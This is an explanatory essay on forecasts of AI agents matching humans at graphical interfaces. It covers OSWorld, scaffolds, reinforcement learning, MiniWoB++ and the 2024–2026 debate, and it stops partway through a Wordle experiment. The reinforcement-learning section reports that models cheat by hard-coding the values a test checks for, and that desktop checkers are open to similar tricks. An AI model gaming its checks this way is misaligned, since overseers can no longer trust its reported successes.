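# Forecasting whether AI agents would match humans at using graphical interfaces by 2025

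## The question and how an agent operates a screen

A graphical user interface (GUI) consists of the windows, buttons, menus and fields through which a person runs software by pointing, clicking and typing. A computer-use agent is an AI system that receives a goal in ordinary language and carries it out on a computer, using the GUI much as a person would and sometimes writing code. Software testers and companies with repetitive office work have used scripts to automate clicking for decades, but a script follows a fixed path. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents*, that someone has to update the script whenever a layout or workflow changes. Language models that also take in images offered a way around this, because they can find the right button in a new screenshot each time.

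In January 2024, a user posted *Will AI automate GUIs by end of 2024?* (2024) on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions and the price serves as a probability. The user thought that agents were quite bad at clicking, reading screenshots and understanding page layouts, but that these weaknesses would soon fade and AI would then "navigate an arbitrary GUI about as well as a human". This broad prediction is more interesting than the actual test, which was much narrower: an agent had to resolve the market itself on spoken instructions. The user eventually resolved the question as NO.

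"By 2025" could mean by the end of December 2024, the deadline on that market, or by the end of December 2025, the deadline in a survey of forecasts for the year by AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI. One survey question, which traders could also bet on in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, was about the top score on OSWorld, a 2024 set of 369 short desktop tasks. The 2025 forecast is easier to score but narrower than the 2024 forecast, which was about any GUI and an unspecified human.

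### One task, step by step

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a typical small task from OSWorld. A Linux machine has a presentation open in LibreOffice Impress, a free alternative to PowerPoint, and the instruction is "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please."

An agent handles this in a loop, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWORLD*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, set out formally. At step *t* the agent receives an observation *o*ₜ and produces an action *a*ₜ. The action changes the state of the machine, and the agent receives the next observation. This goes on until the agent outputs DONE (it takes the task to be finished) or FAIL (it takes the task to be impossible), or until it reaches a cap on the number of steps, which was 15 in their experiments. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) gives a formula for the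 choice of action. Without a term for stored past runs, which only some agents have, it is:

*a*ₜ ~ π(· | *I*, *h*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

Here π is the policy (in practice a language model), *I* is the instruction, and *h*ₜ is the recent history of screenshots and actions. The tilde means that the model samples its action from a probability distribution, so the same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next.

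The simplest observation an agent can receive is a screenshot, which in OSWorld is 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. OpenAI built its Computer-Using Agent to take in pixels and output mouse and keyboard actions. Instead of the screenshot or alongside it, an agent can use the accessibility tree, a text description of the elements on the screen made for assistive software such as screen readers. In a PowerPoint example from Zhang and colleagues, the entry for the "Remove Background" button gives its name, its type and the positions of its four edges, so an agent with the tree doesn't need to find the button in a picture. But trees can be large and slow to generate. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, measured between 3 and 26 seconds to generate one, with LibreOffice among the slow cases because its windows contain so many elements. Some software hardly supports the tree.

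An agent can misread the screen or the instruction at this point. Xie and colleagues saw Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from early 2024, mistake column B of a spreadsheet for column C. In the slide task, the short instruction is ambiguous. If the last two slides are A and B, the result could run A, B, A, B or A, A, B, B. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a variant of the benchmark, uses a later wording that specifies A, B, A, B.

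The agent then needs a plan. A sensible one is to click the second-to-last thumbnail in the strip of slides, hold Shift and click the last one, copy, and paste after slide B. Anyone who knows PowerPoint could guess that this works in Impress. Other programs are harder to guess, and an agent can fail because it does not know the program. Xie and colleagues report on an agent that had to reduce the brightness of a picture in the image editor GIMP. It did not know which menu held the brightness control and tried things at random until it ran out of steps.

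Grounding turns a phrase in a plan, such as "click the last thumbnail", into the pair of coordinates the mouse needs. *ComputerSD* (2026) includes a log from a different Impress task, switching on auto-save. The model outputs a plan to click the Tools menu, then a left click at pixel (251, 68). Its next click, on the Options entry at the bottom of the open menu, goes to (268, 467). Some agents use a second model for grounding. In Agent S2, the open-source agent that Abhyankar and colleagues timed, a large model plans while a much smaller one receives the screenshot and returns coordinates.

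Misclicking was the dominant fault in early 2024. Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed runs by agents that used GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely available model with image input, and found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of them. The comments in the agents' own code often laid out the right steps in detail, so the planning was ahead of the aim, much as the Manifold user had complained. (A failed run can contain several errors, so better aim alone would not necessarily have rescued three quarters of them.)

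After the click, Impress redraws its window and the agent receives a new screenshot, which it can use to check whether both thumbnails are highlighted. Agent S2 has a separate stage for this check, which its developers call reflection. The check matters because a missed click usually leads to more errors. The misplaced click may open a dialog box unrelated to the task, and Xie and colleagues describe agents that kept clicking the same wrong spot or could not return to the task after a pop-up appeared.

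Losing the goal is mostly a problem of *h*ₜ. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* limits the history to the three most recent screenshots and their actions. The instruction stating the goal stays in the input at every step, but the record of earlier actions drops out. An agent that pastes the slides and then spends four steps closing a dialog box may have no record of the paste, and may paste again.

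The last kind of failure is stopping too early. The agent decides when it is done, and a script inspects the machine only afterwards. An agent that duplicates one slide and outputs DONE has failed, even if every click was accurate. The FAIL output exists because about 8% of the tasks are impossible by design, for instance because they ask for a feature that the program lacks. But in some settings Xie and colleagues saw agents give up readily, which made them fail feasible tasks and earned them some undeserved credit on the impossible ones.

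### What a score belongs to

A model such as Claude or GPT only turns input into output, so it needs a program around it, called a scaffold, to operate a computer. The scaffold takes screenshots, passes them to the model and carries out the actions the model returns. It may also add memory, retries, a separate grounding model or a search through written instructions. These additions can raise scores considerably. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025, the model topped the OSWorld ranking at 28% with up to 100 steps per task. Three weeks later, according to Abhyankar and colleagues, the Agent S2 scaffold had a reported score of 34.5% with the same model and half the steps. Anyone making a forecast about "AI" therefore has to decide whether results that depend on a clever scaffold count.

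The question also has to specify whether the agent must use the GUI at all. Many programs have a programming interface (API), a set of commands that other software can call directly. Jia and colleagues gave agents 158 such tools alongside the mouse and keyboard, and they show how one agent used them to complete the slide task. It counted the slides and tried to duplicate slide 24, but the call failed because it gave the wrong target position. It counted again and repeated the mistake, then duplicated slide 23, duplicated slide 24 and saved the file. The tools removed the problem of grounding, since the agent never had to find a thumbnail on the screen. With the tools, the success rate of OpenAI's o3 rose from 8.3% to 20.4% at 15 steps. Claude 4 Sonnet, which was already much better with the mouse, improved only from 40.1% to 43.3% at 50 steps.

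Agents sometimes use code without being told to. Xie and colleagues mention one that had to cut a piece out of a video with GIMP and used a command-line video tool instead. That works for someone who just wants the video, but it is weak evidence about how well agents use GUIs. Zhang and colleagues argue that the appeal of GUI agents is that they can operate software whose APIs are missing or closed to outsiders.

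Any published score depends on these distinctions. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks, each with a starting state and a check at the end, and the success rate is the share of tasks on which an agent passes the check. OSWorld's check covers only the final state of the machine, not how the agent reached it. The ranking of verified results, which the company Yutori reproduces in its *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), therefore has columns for whether an agent used the accessibility tree, whether it could act through code, and whether it had several attempts at each task. Running an agent N times and submitting the attempt that a selector judges best is called best-of-N. The human baseline is the success rate of people on the same tasks. For the original OSWorld it was 72.36%, the figure that most claims of "human level" refer to.

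### What "match humans at arbitrary GUIs" leaves open

The forecast doesn't specify which humans agents must match, which interfaces and task lengths count, or how fast agents must work. People disagree about whether it came true because they answer these questions differently.

The 72.36% human score comes from computer science students with basic software skills who had never seen the tasks or used the programs. Epoch AI suspects that many of the slowest human attempts came from students who were learning a program like GIMP as they worked. These students fairly represent a human facing an arbitrary GUI, but a bookkeeper or designer whose work an agent might take over would presumably score higher and finish sooner. The phrase "a human" in the Manifold premise could refer to either kind of user.

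"Arbitrary" is equally ambiguous. It can mean a GUI picked at random, in which case an agent that handles the common programs will pass most of the time, or it can mean every GUI, in which case a single program the agent can't operate is a counterexample. The market's creator seems to have run into this difficulty, because a follow-up market, Manifold's *What GUI tasks will Claude be able to do automatically*, replaces the general phrase with a list of separate tasks, such as reporting which browser tabs are open or moving a file between folders by dragging it. Feng and Chen (2026), in *How Smart Is Your GUI Agent?*, take the strict reading. They rank autonomy from Level 0 to Level 5, reserve Level 5 for an agent that can operate any software with minimal prior training, and call that a distant goal. They base this on their judgement of the field and ran no test of their own, but it shows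 how demanding the question is if "arbitrary" means "any".

Task length also affects the comparison between agents and humans. The median OSWorld task took the students about 112 seconds. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes a separate benchmark from 2026 whose 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of roughly 1.6 hours, about fifty times as long. Tasks that long need a second kind of score. The full-completion score counts only the tasks on which an agent passes every check, while the partial score averages the share of checks passed, so an agent that finishes very few tasks can still get a respectable partial score. Humans also get fewer of the longer tasks right. Xie and colleagues found that their students correctly completed 84.91% of the tasks that took them under a minute, but only 49.57% of those that took more than three minutes.

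Success rates don't account for time, except through the cap on steps, and the Manifold market allowed a generous 30 minutes for a job of a few clicks. In mid-2025 Abhyankar and colleagues timed an agent that took 12 minutes to set two paragraphs to double spacing, which a typical user should manage in under 30 seconds. Most of the delay came from calls to the large model for planning and reflection, and late steps could take three times as long as early ones because the input to the model grew with every step. They also tried a score that weights each success by its efficiency, so an agent that takes 12 steps where a person needs 6 earns half a point. UI-TARS-1.5, ByteDance's agent, led Agent S2 running on Gemini 2.5 by 42.5% to 41.4% on plain success rate, but Agent S2 led by 28.2% to 23.7% on the efficiency-weighted score.

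## The case for early arrival

People who expected agents to match humans soon knew that the agents of early 2024 were slow and often clicked in the wrong place. They argued that developers already had most of the parts of a good agent and a way to train the rest.

### Models that could already read a screen

GUI agents existed before large language models, but the earlier ones mostly learned by trial and error and coped badly with anything new. In *PhD Research Question 2*, a plan for doctoral research, Sager (2024) argued that language models had changed this. They need fewer examples and adapt better to unfamiliar environments because they have already learned from huge amounts of text and can plan step by step. For example, a model trained on help pages about spreadsheets can guess roughly where to find the command that sorts a column, even in a program it has never operated. Sager wanted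 to build an agent that would take only the screen's pixels as input and act only through the mouse and keyboard.

What these models lacked was grounding. In the failed runs that Xie and colleagues examined, the plans were often right and the clicks were wrong. Optimists could take this as good news, since finding a button in a picture is a much narrower problem than knowing what to do with it. In E2B's *How I taught an AI to use a computer*, a developer at the company, which provides virtual machines for agents, recounts working on this problem. Some existing tools put an older kind of computer-vision model between the screen and the language model. Such models recognised text and some icons, but they could not tell a text field from a button. The developer then came across vision-language models that output precise coordinates on an image. Claude and Gemini could do this but were closed,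 whereas a research team had published the weights of its model, OS-Atlas, along with an account of the training. An independent developer could therefore add grounding to an agent without having to invent it. (A model that outputs coordinates can of course still output the wrong ones.)

### How a check becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning offered a way to improve both the plans and the clicks. A model attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The hard part is usually getting a trustworthy score. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2025 that humans are poor judges of answers, partly because they are biased by length. He said reinforcement learning on language models had "finally worked" over the previous year because developers used problems that a computer can grade,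 such as maths with a known answer or code that has to pass tests.

Many screen tasks are like this. In the slide task from OSWorld, a script can open the saved presentation after the agent outputs DONE and look at whether it ends with slides A, B, A, B. A benchmark uses the result as a score, but a developer can use the same result as a reward for the whole run τ, meaning the full sequence of screenshots and actions:

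*R*(τ) = 1 if the final state passes the check, and 0 otherwise

Training then searches for values of the model's parameters θ that make the average reward as high as possible:

*J*(θ) = E[*R*(τ)], with runs τ sampled from the policy π with parameters θ

Since every reward is 0 or 1, this average is the success rate, so the developer is training the model directly on the quantity a benchmark measures.

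One simple method is to run the agent several times on the same task and compare the attempts. Suppose that two attempts out of eight pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each passing run gets a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each failing run gets −0.25. With *wᵢ* as the weight of run *i*, the parameters move in this direction:

Σᵢ *wᵢ* Σₜ ∇ log π(*a*ₜ | *I*, *h*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

The term after the second sum is the change in θ that would make the action at step *t* more likely. Actions in passing runs become more likely and actions in failing runs less likely, without anyone having to identify which click was the mistake. Useless clicks in a passing run get the same boost as helpful ones, but over many runs the helpful actions should be boosted more.

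The same approach works for grounding alone. A developer who blogs as sdan trained a small model with group relative policy optimization, a method of this family, and gave each click a reward of 1 if it landed inside the target element and 0 if it didn't.

If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. Douglas said in the interview that a model has to succeed sometimes to learn. Older reinforcement-learning systems made little progress for a long time while they worked out the basics, but language models can usually do some of the easy tasks from the start. Optimists therefore emphasize the two ideas together, because general training gets an agent its first few successes and reinforcement learning can build on those.

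Reinforcement learning has drawbacks. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic colleague who took part in the same interview, noted that a language model in ordinary training gets feedback on every word it predicts, while reinforcement learning may provide a single signal at the end of a long attempt. Douglas treated this as a budgeting problem in which a laboratory can either pay people to break tasks into smaller steps with their own rewards or spend the money on computing power and let the model keep trying. He also admitted that models cheat, for example by hard-coding the value that a coding test checks for. A script that inspects a desktop is open to similar tricks. It also gives the full reward to an agent that changes a file with a typed command instead of the GUI, so this kind of training should make agents better at finishing computer tasks, but not necessarily at using GUIs.

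### The precedent of MiniWoB++

This approach had already reached human level in one case by 2024. In *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* (2022), Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent on MiniWoB++, a suite of 104 small tasks in a web browser. The easiest involve clicking a particular button, and the harder ones include filling in a form to book a flight that meets certain conditions. Code scores the outcome of each task.

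The researchers collected 2.4 million demonstrations from 77 people, about 6,300 hours of work. They trained their agent, CC-Net, by giving equal weight to imitation, in which it predicted what a person would do next, and reinforcement learning. Either method alone did much worse. Six hours of demonstrations gave no real gain over reinforcement learning alone, but results kept improving up to the full dataset, which was roughly 400 times the size of those in earlier studies. Averaged over the whole suite, CC-Net matched the human participants. An agent trained on all 104 tasks also needed less practice on each one than an agent trained on that task alone, so some of the skill carried over between tasks. Humphreys and colleagues concluded that they might have a formula for controlling computers "in general, as a human would".

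This was encouraging, but success on MiniWoB++ was limited evidence about ordinary software. CC-Net's screen input was 165 by 220 pixels, less than a fiftieth as many as in an OSWorld screenshot. CC-Net also depended on the Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's text description of the elements on a page, and its performance dropped by 75% without it. The instructions came from templates whose wording exactly matched the scoring code, so the agent never had to interpret a vague request.

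The human-level average is also less reliable than it sounds. CC-Net scored zero on finding and deleting a file through a Unix terminal, a task people did well after some training. People almost always failed a task with moving items, probably because of network lag, and this lowered the human average. The researchers had the resources for only one training run per condition, so nobody knows how much the result would vary between runs.

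More importantly, CC-Net had practised on all 104 tasks. Humphreys and colleagues argue that it can't have memorised the answers, because the flight-booking task alone has more than 1.9 billion variations. That is a good reply for variations of a familiar task, but it doesn't show how the agent would do in a program it hadn't trained on, and "an arbitrary GUI" includes many such programs.

Researchers removed some of the limitations quickly. *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (2023) describes an agent, built on a general language model, that beat the best imitation-trained agents on MiniWoB++ by 37 percentage points and the best reinforcement-learning agents by 27. Only CC-Net, which was trained on millions of demonstrations, scored higher. A few months later, *From Pixels to UI Actions* (2023) presented Pix2Act, an agent that worked from the image of the page and averaged about 96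 out of 100 on 59 of the MiniWoB++ tasks. Agents therefore did not need the page's text, at least for tasks this small.

### Products from the large laboratories

Optimists could also point to the companies now investing in the problem. Anthropic released computer use to developers and researchers in October 2024. The announcement, which the education writer Leon Furze (2026) quotes in *Computer Using AI is Solved*, gives the example of filling out a form with data from the user's computer and the web. Claude could turn this instruction into commands to check a spreadsheet, move the cursor to open a browser, go to the right pages and fill in the form. According to Furze, this first version ran only inside a virtual computer with a limited browser and a handful of programs such as LibreOffice. The hardware news site TechPowerUp, in *Anthropic Develops AI Model That Can Use Computers, Updates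 Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, called it experimental and prone to "dumb" mistakes.

OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with a research preview of Operator, an agent that carries out tasks on the web for its user. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the model behind it, which combines GPT-4o's ability to read images with reasoning trained through reinforcement learning. The model works with the buttons, menus and text fields that people see, so it needs no special API for a website or operating system. Operator put the optimists' approach into a commercial product. OpenAI presented the model as "a universal interface for AI to interact with the digital world", which also explains the investment, since a model that could use graphical interfaces could use nearly all software.

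Google released its own model, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, in October 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) tried a demo on the site of Browserbase, a company that hosts browsers for agents, and reported that the model had solved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. He later corrected himself because Browserbase's own software had solved it, which shows that even an experienced observer can credit a model with something the scaffold did.

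Furze (2024), in *Claude Computer Use*, called Anthropic's release the next ChatGPT moment within days of the launch. In February 2025 he predicted that every major browser and operating system would have an assistant like Operator within 12 months. In 2026 he could list a Claude extension for Chrome, a Copilot feature in Microsoft's Edge browser, and OpenAI's own browser, Atlas. But a product launch is weak evidence that the product is good. Furze had not met anyone who knew the Edge feature existed, and OpenAI had retired Atlas as a separate product and moved its features into the ChatGPT app.

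### What two Anthropic researchers predicted

Douglas and Bricken gave the most detailed forecast from inside a laboratory in their interview with Patel. Patel asked them why anyone should think good computer use was only months away. He said researchers had already trained a language model on two trillion tokens (word fragments) in 2007, but the field still needed many new techniques before such models became useful. He suggested that computer use might be at a similarly early stage.

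Douglas replied that computer use was not fundamentally different from software engineering. Models, he said, could already take in a screen as tokens, draw boxes around the things on it and reason about difficult concepts. The only difference he saw was that computer use was "slightly harder" to turn into a feedback loop than maths or coding. *Computer Use* (Su, 2025) also connects that year's optimism to the startling progress in those two fields.

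Douglas conceded that he had expected agents to be a bit better at computer use by then, and he blamed a lack of effort. Coding was very valuable and easier to train, so laboratories sensibly put people on it first. He added that researchers like to work on the kinds of intelligence they respect in themselves, and they respect an AI that beats them in a maths competition more than one that builds a better Excel model. He was in a position to know how Anthropic set its priorities. Still, the explanation is convenient for optimists, because they can then blame slow progress on neglect rather than on the difficulty of the problem.

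Patel pressed them for specific tasks and dates:

| Task | Date | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Apply three effects in a row in Photoshop, including some selection | May 2026 | Douglas: "Totally" |
| Book a flight | May 2026 | Douglas: yes |
| Click through TurboTax, a tax program, and fill in the boxes | May 2026 | Both: yes |
| Do Patel's taxes autonomously, with a high degree of trust | May 2026 | Douglas: no |
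| Fill in receipts for company expense reports reliably | End of 2026 | Douglas: "Absolutely" |
| Tell the user which items it is unsure about | End of 2026 | Douglas: yes, though "somewhat tricky" |
| Do the whole of someone's taxes, including the search through the inbox | End of 2026 | Douglas: if someone at a laboratory cares about it |

All of these dates fall after the end of 2025. Even two researchers who were about as optimistic as anyone in the field, and who knew what their company was working on, argued in May 2025 only that agents would become reliable at everyday office tasks soon after the 2025 deadline.

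Patel objected that "if someone cares about it" was not a real prediction. He took it to mean that an agent would be good only at what it had specifically trained for. Bricken thought that a general agent could manage the taxes, and that the trouble was connecting it to all of the user's accounts and giving it a memory. Earlier in the interview he had also questioned whether people are so different, since someone who has to edit a photo in Photoshop for the first time will probably watch a demonstration online. An agent that needs some training on a new program may therefore not be so far behind, although the human gets by with one video. Bricken had himself seen a very early internal version successfully plan a camping trip through a difficult US government booking site. He thought agents lacked reliability on websites full of cookie banners and other interruptions.

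Patel (2025) gave a stronger version of the forecast in an essay the next month, writing that the two researchers expected an agent by the end of 2026 that would respond to "Go do my taxes" by searching emails and orders, chasing people for invoices, asking about the unclear cases and submitting the form. In the interview, they had agreed to parts of this and attached a condition to the rest.

### "For the most part" solved

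By 2026, optimists were basing their case on agents they used every day. In May, Li wrote in *The Case for GUI Agents* (2026) that his time at the computer had dropped from eight hours a day to about two. Li runs Simular, which sells a computer-use agent called Sai, so he is not a neutral source. He estimated that coding agents could handle about 80% of common tasks through APIs and commands, and thought GUI agents could do the rest. He expected dramatic improvement during 2026 but acknowledged that Sai could not yet do all of his desktop work.

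Furze went further on 6 September 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. He wrote that with these two models, computer use appears to have been solved "for the most part". His examples are simple, and most come from making the article itself. He also regularly has Claude manage parts of his website, update course materials and do business administration in his browser. He does not think this amounts to artificial general intelligence.

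Other users reported harder tasks. The developer Manton Reece (2026) found that Astra could operate Acorn, a Mac image editor, and use its selection tools to crop out complex areas very quickly. That is close to the Photoshop job Patel had asked about, and it takes the kind of precise mouse work that agents failed at in early 2024. On the podcast How I AI, the host gave Astra a messy existing workflow in Flora, a tool for building image-processing steps by connecting boxes on a canvas. Astra imported new pictures, added and connected the boxes, chose the models and the aspect ratio, and wrote new prompts based on earlier examples. The host got three usable source images for the designer.

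These are real programs with awkward interfaces, so the examples are strong evidence that agents can use a mouse. But users tend to publish the attempts that impressed them. Reece and the podcast host describe Astra's successes but don't say how often it failed or compare it with a person doing the same job, so their examples can't show that it works "about as well as a human".

Everyday success can also overstate an agent's skill with GUIs. According to Digital Trends' *Claude can now use your computer while you get other things done*, Claude first looks for a direct connection to a service such as Gmail or Slack, then tries the browser, and operates the rest of the screen only when neither works. This avoidance of the interface is one of the main complaints in Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026), a start-up's essay published two months before Furze's. The essay also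 cites a best completion rate of 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0, but it predates both Fable 5.1 and Astra.

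## The case for a later date

Sceptics agreed that agents would improve but doubted that only a small part of the ability needed to match humans was missing. One of the first tests they could cite appeared in the same month as the Manifold market.

### The gap in January 2024

*VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 910 tasks across three self-hosted websites: a classified ads site, a shop and a forum with content from Reddit. Every task requires looking at pictures, such as finding the cheapest red blanket in a certain category. The best agent, which used GPT-4V, completed 16.37% of the tasks, while seven college students completed 88.70% of a sample of 230. A Manifold trader quoted both figures in a comment and concluded that AI had "a way to go" before it could browse the web like a human, but wasn't sure whether resolving a market was one of the easier tasks.

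The agent failed about five tasks in six, even though a script did most of the grounding (working out where on the screen to click) for it. The script drew a numbered box around everything on the page that a user could click, and the agent only had to output the right number. This made the result worse for the optimists than the failure rate alone, because they thought grounding was the main thing that language models lacked.

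Optimists could reply that this was a starting point, since Koh and colleagues gave the models instructions and three worked examples but no training on web tasks. Access to images also helped a great deal, as GPT-4 scored only 7.25% with just a text description of the page. Agents could also beat the human score, because some students gave up after searching for a particular post for 5 to 10 minutes, and others picked the "cheapest" product without looking through all the pages. Koh and colleagues expected strong agents to do better than people on such tasks.

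A single measurement couldn't show how fast the gap would close. To argue for a later date, sceptics needed a reason to think training would be slow or the task was harder than it looked.

### Why training might take years

Patel, who noted that he is not an AI researcher, argued in his June 2025 essay that training would be slow. His first concern was the length of each attempt. An agent might have to work on someone's taxes for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had earned a reward. Eight attempts at such a task take 16 hours of agent time and produce only eight pass-or-fail results, compared with 16 minutes for eight attempts at a two-minute task. The attempts can run side by side, but the developer still has to pay for the computing power, and images take more of it than text. Long tasks also give an agent more chances to make mistakes, so it's more likely that all eight attempts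 fail and the model learns nothing.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered the essay point by point in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He thought a developer could split the taxes into small jobs and give the agent clear feedback on each one. He argued that almost all computer work is like this, and that people, too, rarely work for hours without being able to check anything. In his view, an agent that could click buttons and navigate menus with very high reliability would already be most of the way to doing such work.

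This works well for steps that can be judged right or wrong on their own, such as copying the total from a receipt. It works less well for deciding whether a dinner was a business expense, because that may depend on an email the agent hasn't read, and a wrong decision can look fine to someone who checks only that step. Mowshowitz answered that the agent could ask the taxpayer, as human accountants do. To do that, the agent has to recognise that it doesn't know whether the dinner counts.

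In the interview *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Douglas had suggested a simpler solution to Patel: using more computing power. When Patel raised the burden of processing images, Douglas said it was "not that bad". Patel also recalled that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put spending on reinforcement learning at about $1 million, compared with hundreds of millions for a base model. Douglas explained that laboratories wanted to be sure of the method before they paid for a large run. He said OpenAI had already used ten times as much computing power for o3 as for o1, and everyone else was scaling up too. On this view, slow feedback mainly adds expense, and in 2025 the laboratories could still afford to spend far more.

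Patel's second concern was the lack of data. Language models learned from the huge amount of text on the internet, but there is no comparable stock of recordings of people using computers. He quoted the start-up Mechanize, which asked readers to imagine training GPT-4 on all the text available in 1980. Patel admitted that text might already teach a model a lot about how interfaces work, but he had seen no public evidence that models had begun to need less data, especially in an area where they had so little practice.

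One reply is to make the recordings. *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (ishankhire, 2026), a blogger's summary of Patel's interview with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, describes a method in which the model first imitates recordings of people and then goes through reinforcement learning, much like the method of Humphreys and colleagues. Their experiment on MiniWoB++ shows that this can work, but it used about 60 hours of demonstrations for each tiny task. A modern language model should need much less, since the text it was trained on already describes buttons and forms. Patel wanted evidence of how much less.

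The other reply is to let agents practise in simulated software. Patel (2025) wrote in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that a supply chain of companies was building environments for teaching AI models to navigate a browser or make financial models in Excel. He did not find this reassuring, arguing that there is no point in teaching models each skill in advance if they will soon learn on the job by themselves.

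That is a good argument against people who expect a human-like learner soon and are also excited about practice environments. It is weaker against someone who only wants an agent to handle common office programs, because practising on those programs is a sensible way to learn them. But if the skill doesn't carry over to other software, someone has to build a new environment for each kind of program, and reaching "an arbitrary GUI" that way would take a long time.

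Finally, Patel thought that people underestimate how long it takes to make simple ideas work. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a seemingly simple way it had trained R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, by having a model attempt maths and coding problems with checkable answers. Yet by Patel's count, OpenAI took two years after launching GPT-4 to release o1, its first model of this kind. He expected computer use to be "much gnarlier".

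Mowshowitz replied that most of those two years went by before anyone had committed to the idea. He estimated roughly four months from a one-sentence idea that was known to work to a full implementation, but gave no source. He also expected that laboratories would have far more resources this time and that reasoning models would help with the research. Both men were generalising from one case, so neither estimate deserves much weight.

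### The dates the sceptics gave

Patel offered an even bet that by 2028 an AI could do the taxes for his small business from start to finish as well as a competent general manager could in a week. He compared computer use to language models, saying it was in its "GPT 2 era" and that doing a business's taxes would be an advance comparable to GPT-4. Language models had taken four years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which would point to 2029, but he thought the additional researchers and computing power now available might make up for the lack of data.

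He also expected "really cool" demonstrations in 2026 and 2027. His forecast was about a week-long project with nobody stepping in, so an impressive demonstration of an agent cropping a picture in 2026 is not evidence against it.

Others in the debate were not far from Patel, and none of them defended the end of 2025 for work of this kind. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, commented under the essay that he expected a superhuman AI programmer by early 2028, which he said roughly corresponded to Patel's tax milestone. Mowshowitz was inclined to bet on an earlier date than Patel's. Karpathy, who had seen an earlier attempt to train agents on web pages as a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the original MiniWoB, was more pessimistic. ishankhire reports that he estimated about a decade for AI to do everything a worker can do, including computer use.

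### More than clicks and typing

Patel worried about how fast developers could train agents. Su, a computer scientist at Ohio State University, argued that using a computer is much harder than it seems. He called it a modern case of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as playing checkers, can be easy for machines, while things a one-year-old does without effort can be very hard for them.

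Su's historical example is the Summer Vision Project of 1966, in which MIT researchers asked a group of undergraduates to spend a summer on a program that would describe the objects in an image. By then, one program had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics, and another had learned to beat strong amateurs at checkers. Good image captioning took another five decades. Su argued that something similar was happening in 2025, when models performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad but completed only about 30% to 60% of the mostly simple tasks on computer-use benchmarks. Many real uses would need a success rate of at least 95%.

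The usual explanation of Moravec's paradox is that sight and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while symbolic thought has had at most two million. This only partly applies to computer use. Looking at a screen relies on eyesight, which is very old, but humans didn't evolve to use dropdown menus, and many people find them difficult. The paradox is a useful warning against judging how hard a task is for AI by how easy it feels to people, but it doesn't show that computer use will also take decades.

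Su argued more specifically that a GUI shows only part of the program behind it. A website's checkout page, for example, doesn't show all the rules about the order of steps. Some shops require a login and an address before they take payment, while others take payment first and create the account later. Shops also differ in whether they check the postcode as the customer types it or after the form is submitted. An agent has to work out these rules from what it sees, so it can click every button accurately and still get stuck. This might explain why the numbered boxes in *VisualWebArena* helped so little. Su doubted that a single model could ever capture all these differences between websites, which also keep changing.

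People also use knowledge that isn't on the screen. Someone ordering groceries knows which brands the family likes and when to buy the cheap version, and an office worker knows who has to approve a purchase. Su's extreme example is the control panel for Amazon's cloud services (AWS), which offers hundreds of tools that users can combine into thousands of workflows. He thought a general agent was unlikely to pick up such knowledge without learning on the job for a long time.

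Optimists can use the same example, because professionals typically need months of training to earn an AWS certification, and a person opening the panel for the first time would do badly too. Mowshowitz made this point about employees in general, noting that companies invest years in training people, while hardly anyone had put comparable effort into training an AI for one particular job. Su's hidden knowledge is therefore a much smaller obstacle if "a human" means a newcomer rather than an experienced member of staff.

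Su didn't give a date, and he was less negative than the comparison with 1966 suggests. He wrote that agents might "kind of work" for years without being truly autonomous. He granted that language models' existing knowledge helps them search for a solution, which is why reinforcement learning had begun to work outside toy problems. He considered it an open question whether a model trained in simulated software would cope with real software that differs from it. He also saw a way around Patel's data problem. The internet mostly contains finished work, such as published research papers, but agents that learn from activity on computers could also learn how people produce it.

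Patel was less hopeful about learning on the job. He compared instructing a current model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one failed attempt and writing instructions for the next. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the way models learned differed from human learning only in degree. He thought models were worse than people at learning from few examples and at judging whether they had done something well, but were improving at both. An experiment published a few months earlier had tested how well models could judge their own performance on tasks done with a mouse and keyboard.

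### Wordle with a mouse and keyboard

In *Putting AI agents through their paces on general tasks*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Perez-Cruz and Shin (2025) had agents play games on the *New York Times* website. Their main test was Wordle, in which the player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word. After each guess, the tiles turn green for a correct letter in the right place, yellow for a correct letter in the wrong place, and grey for a letter that isn't in the word.

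Researchers gave Anthropic's Claude with computer use a single prompt, and it played 63 daily puzzles between November 2024 and January 2025. Claude was good at the parts that troubled earlier agents. It found the page, accepted the privacy settings, closed the instructions and started to play. If a click had no effect, it tried again or did something else. The researchers intervened only to re-centre the screen so that the whole board was visible.

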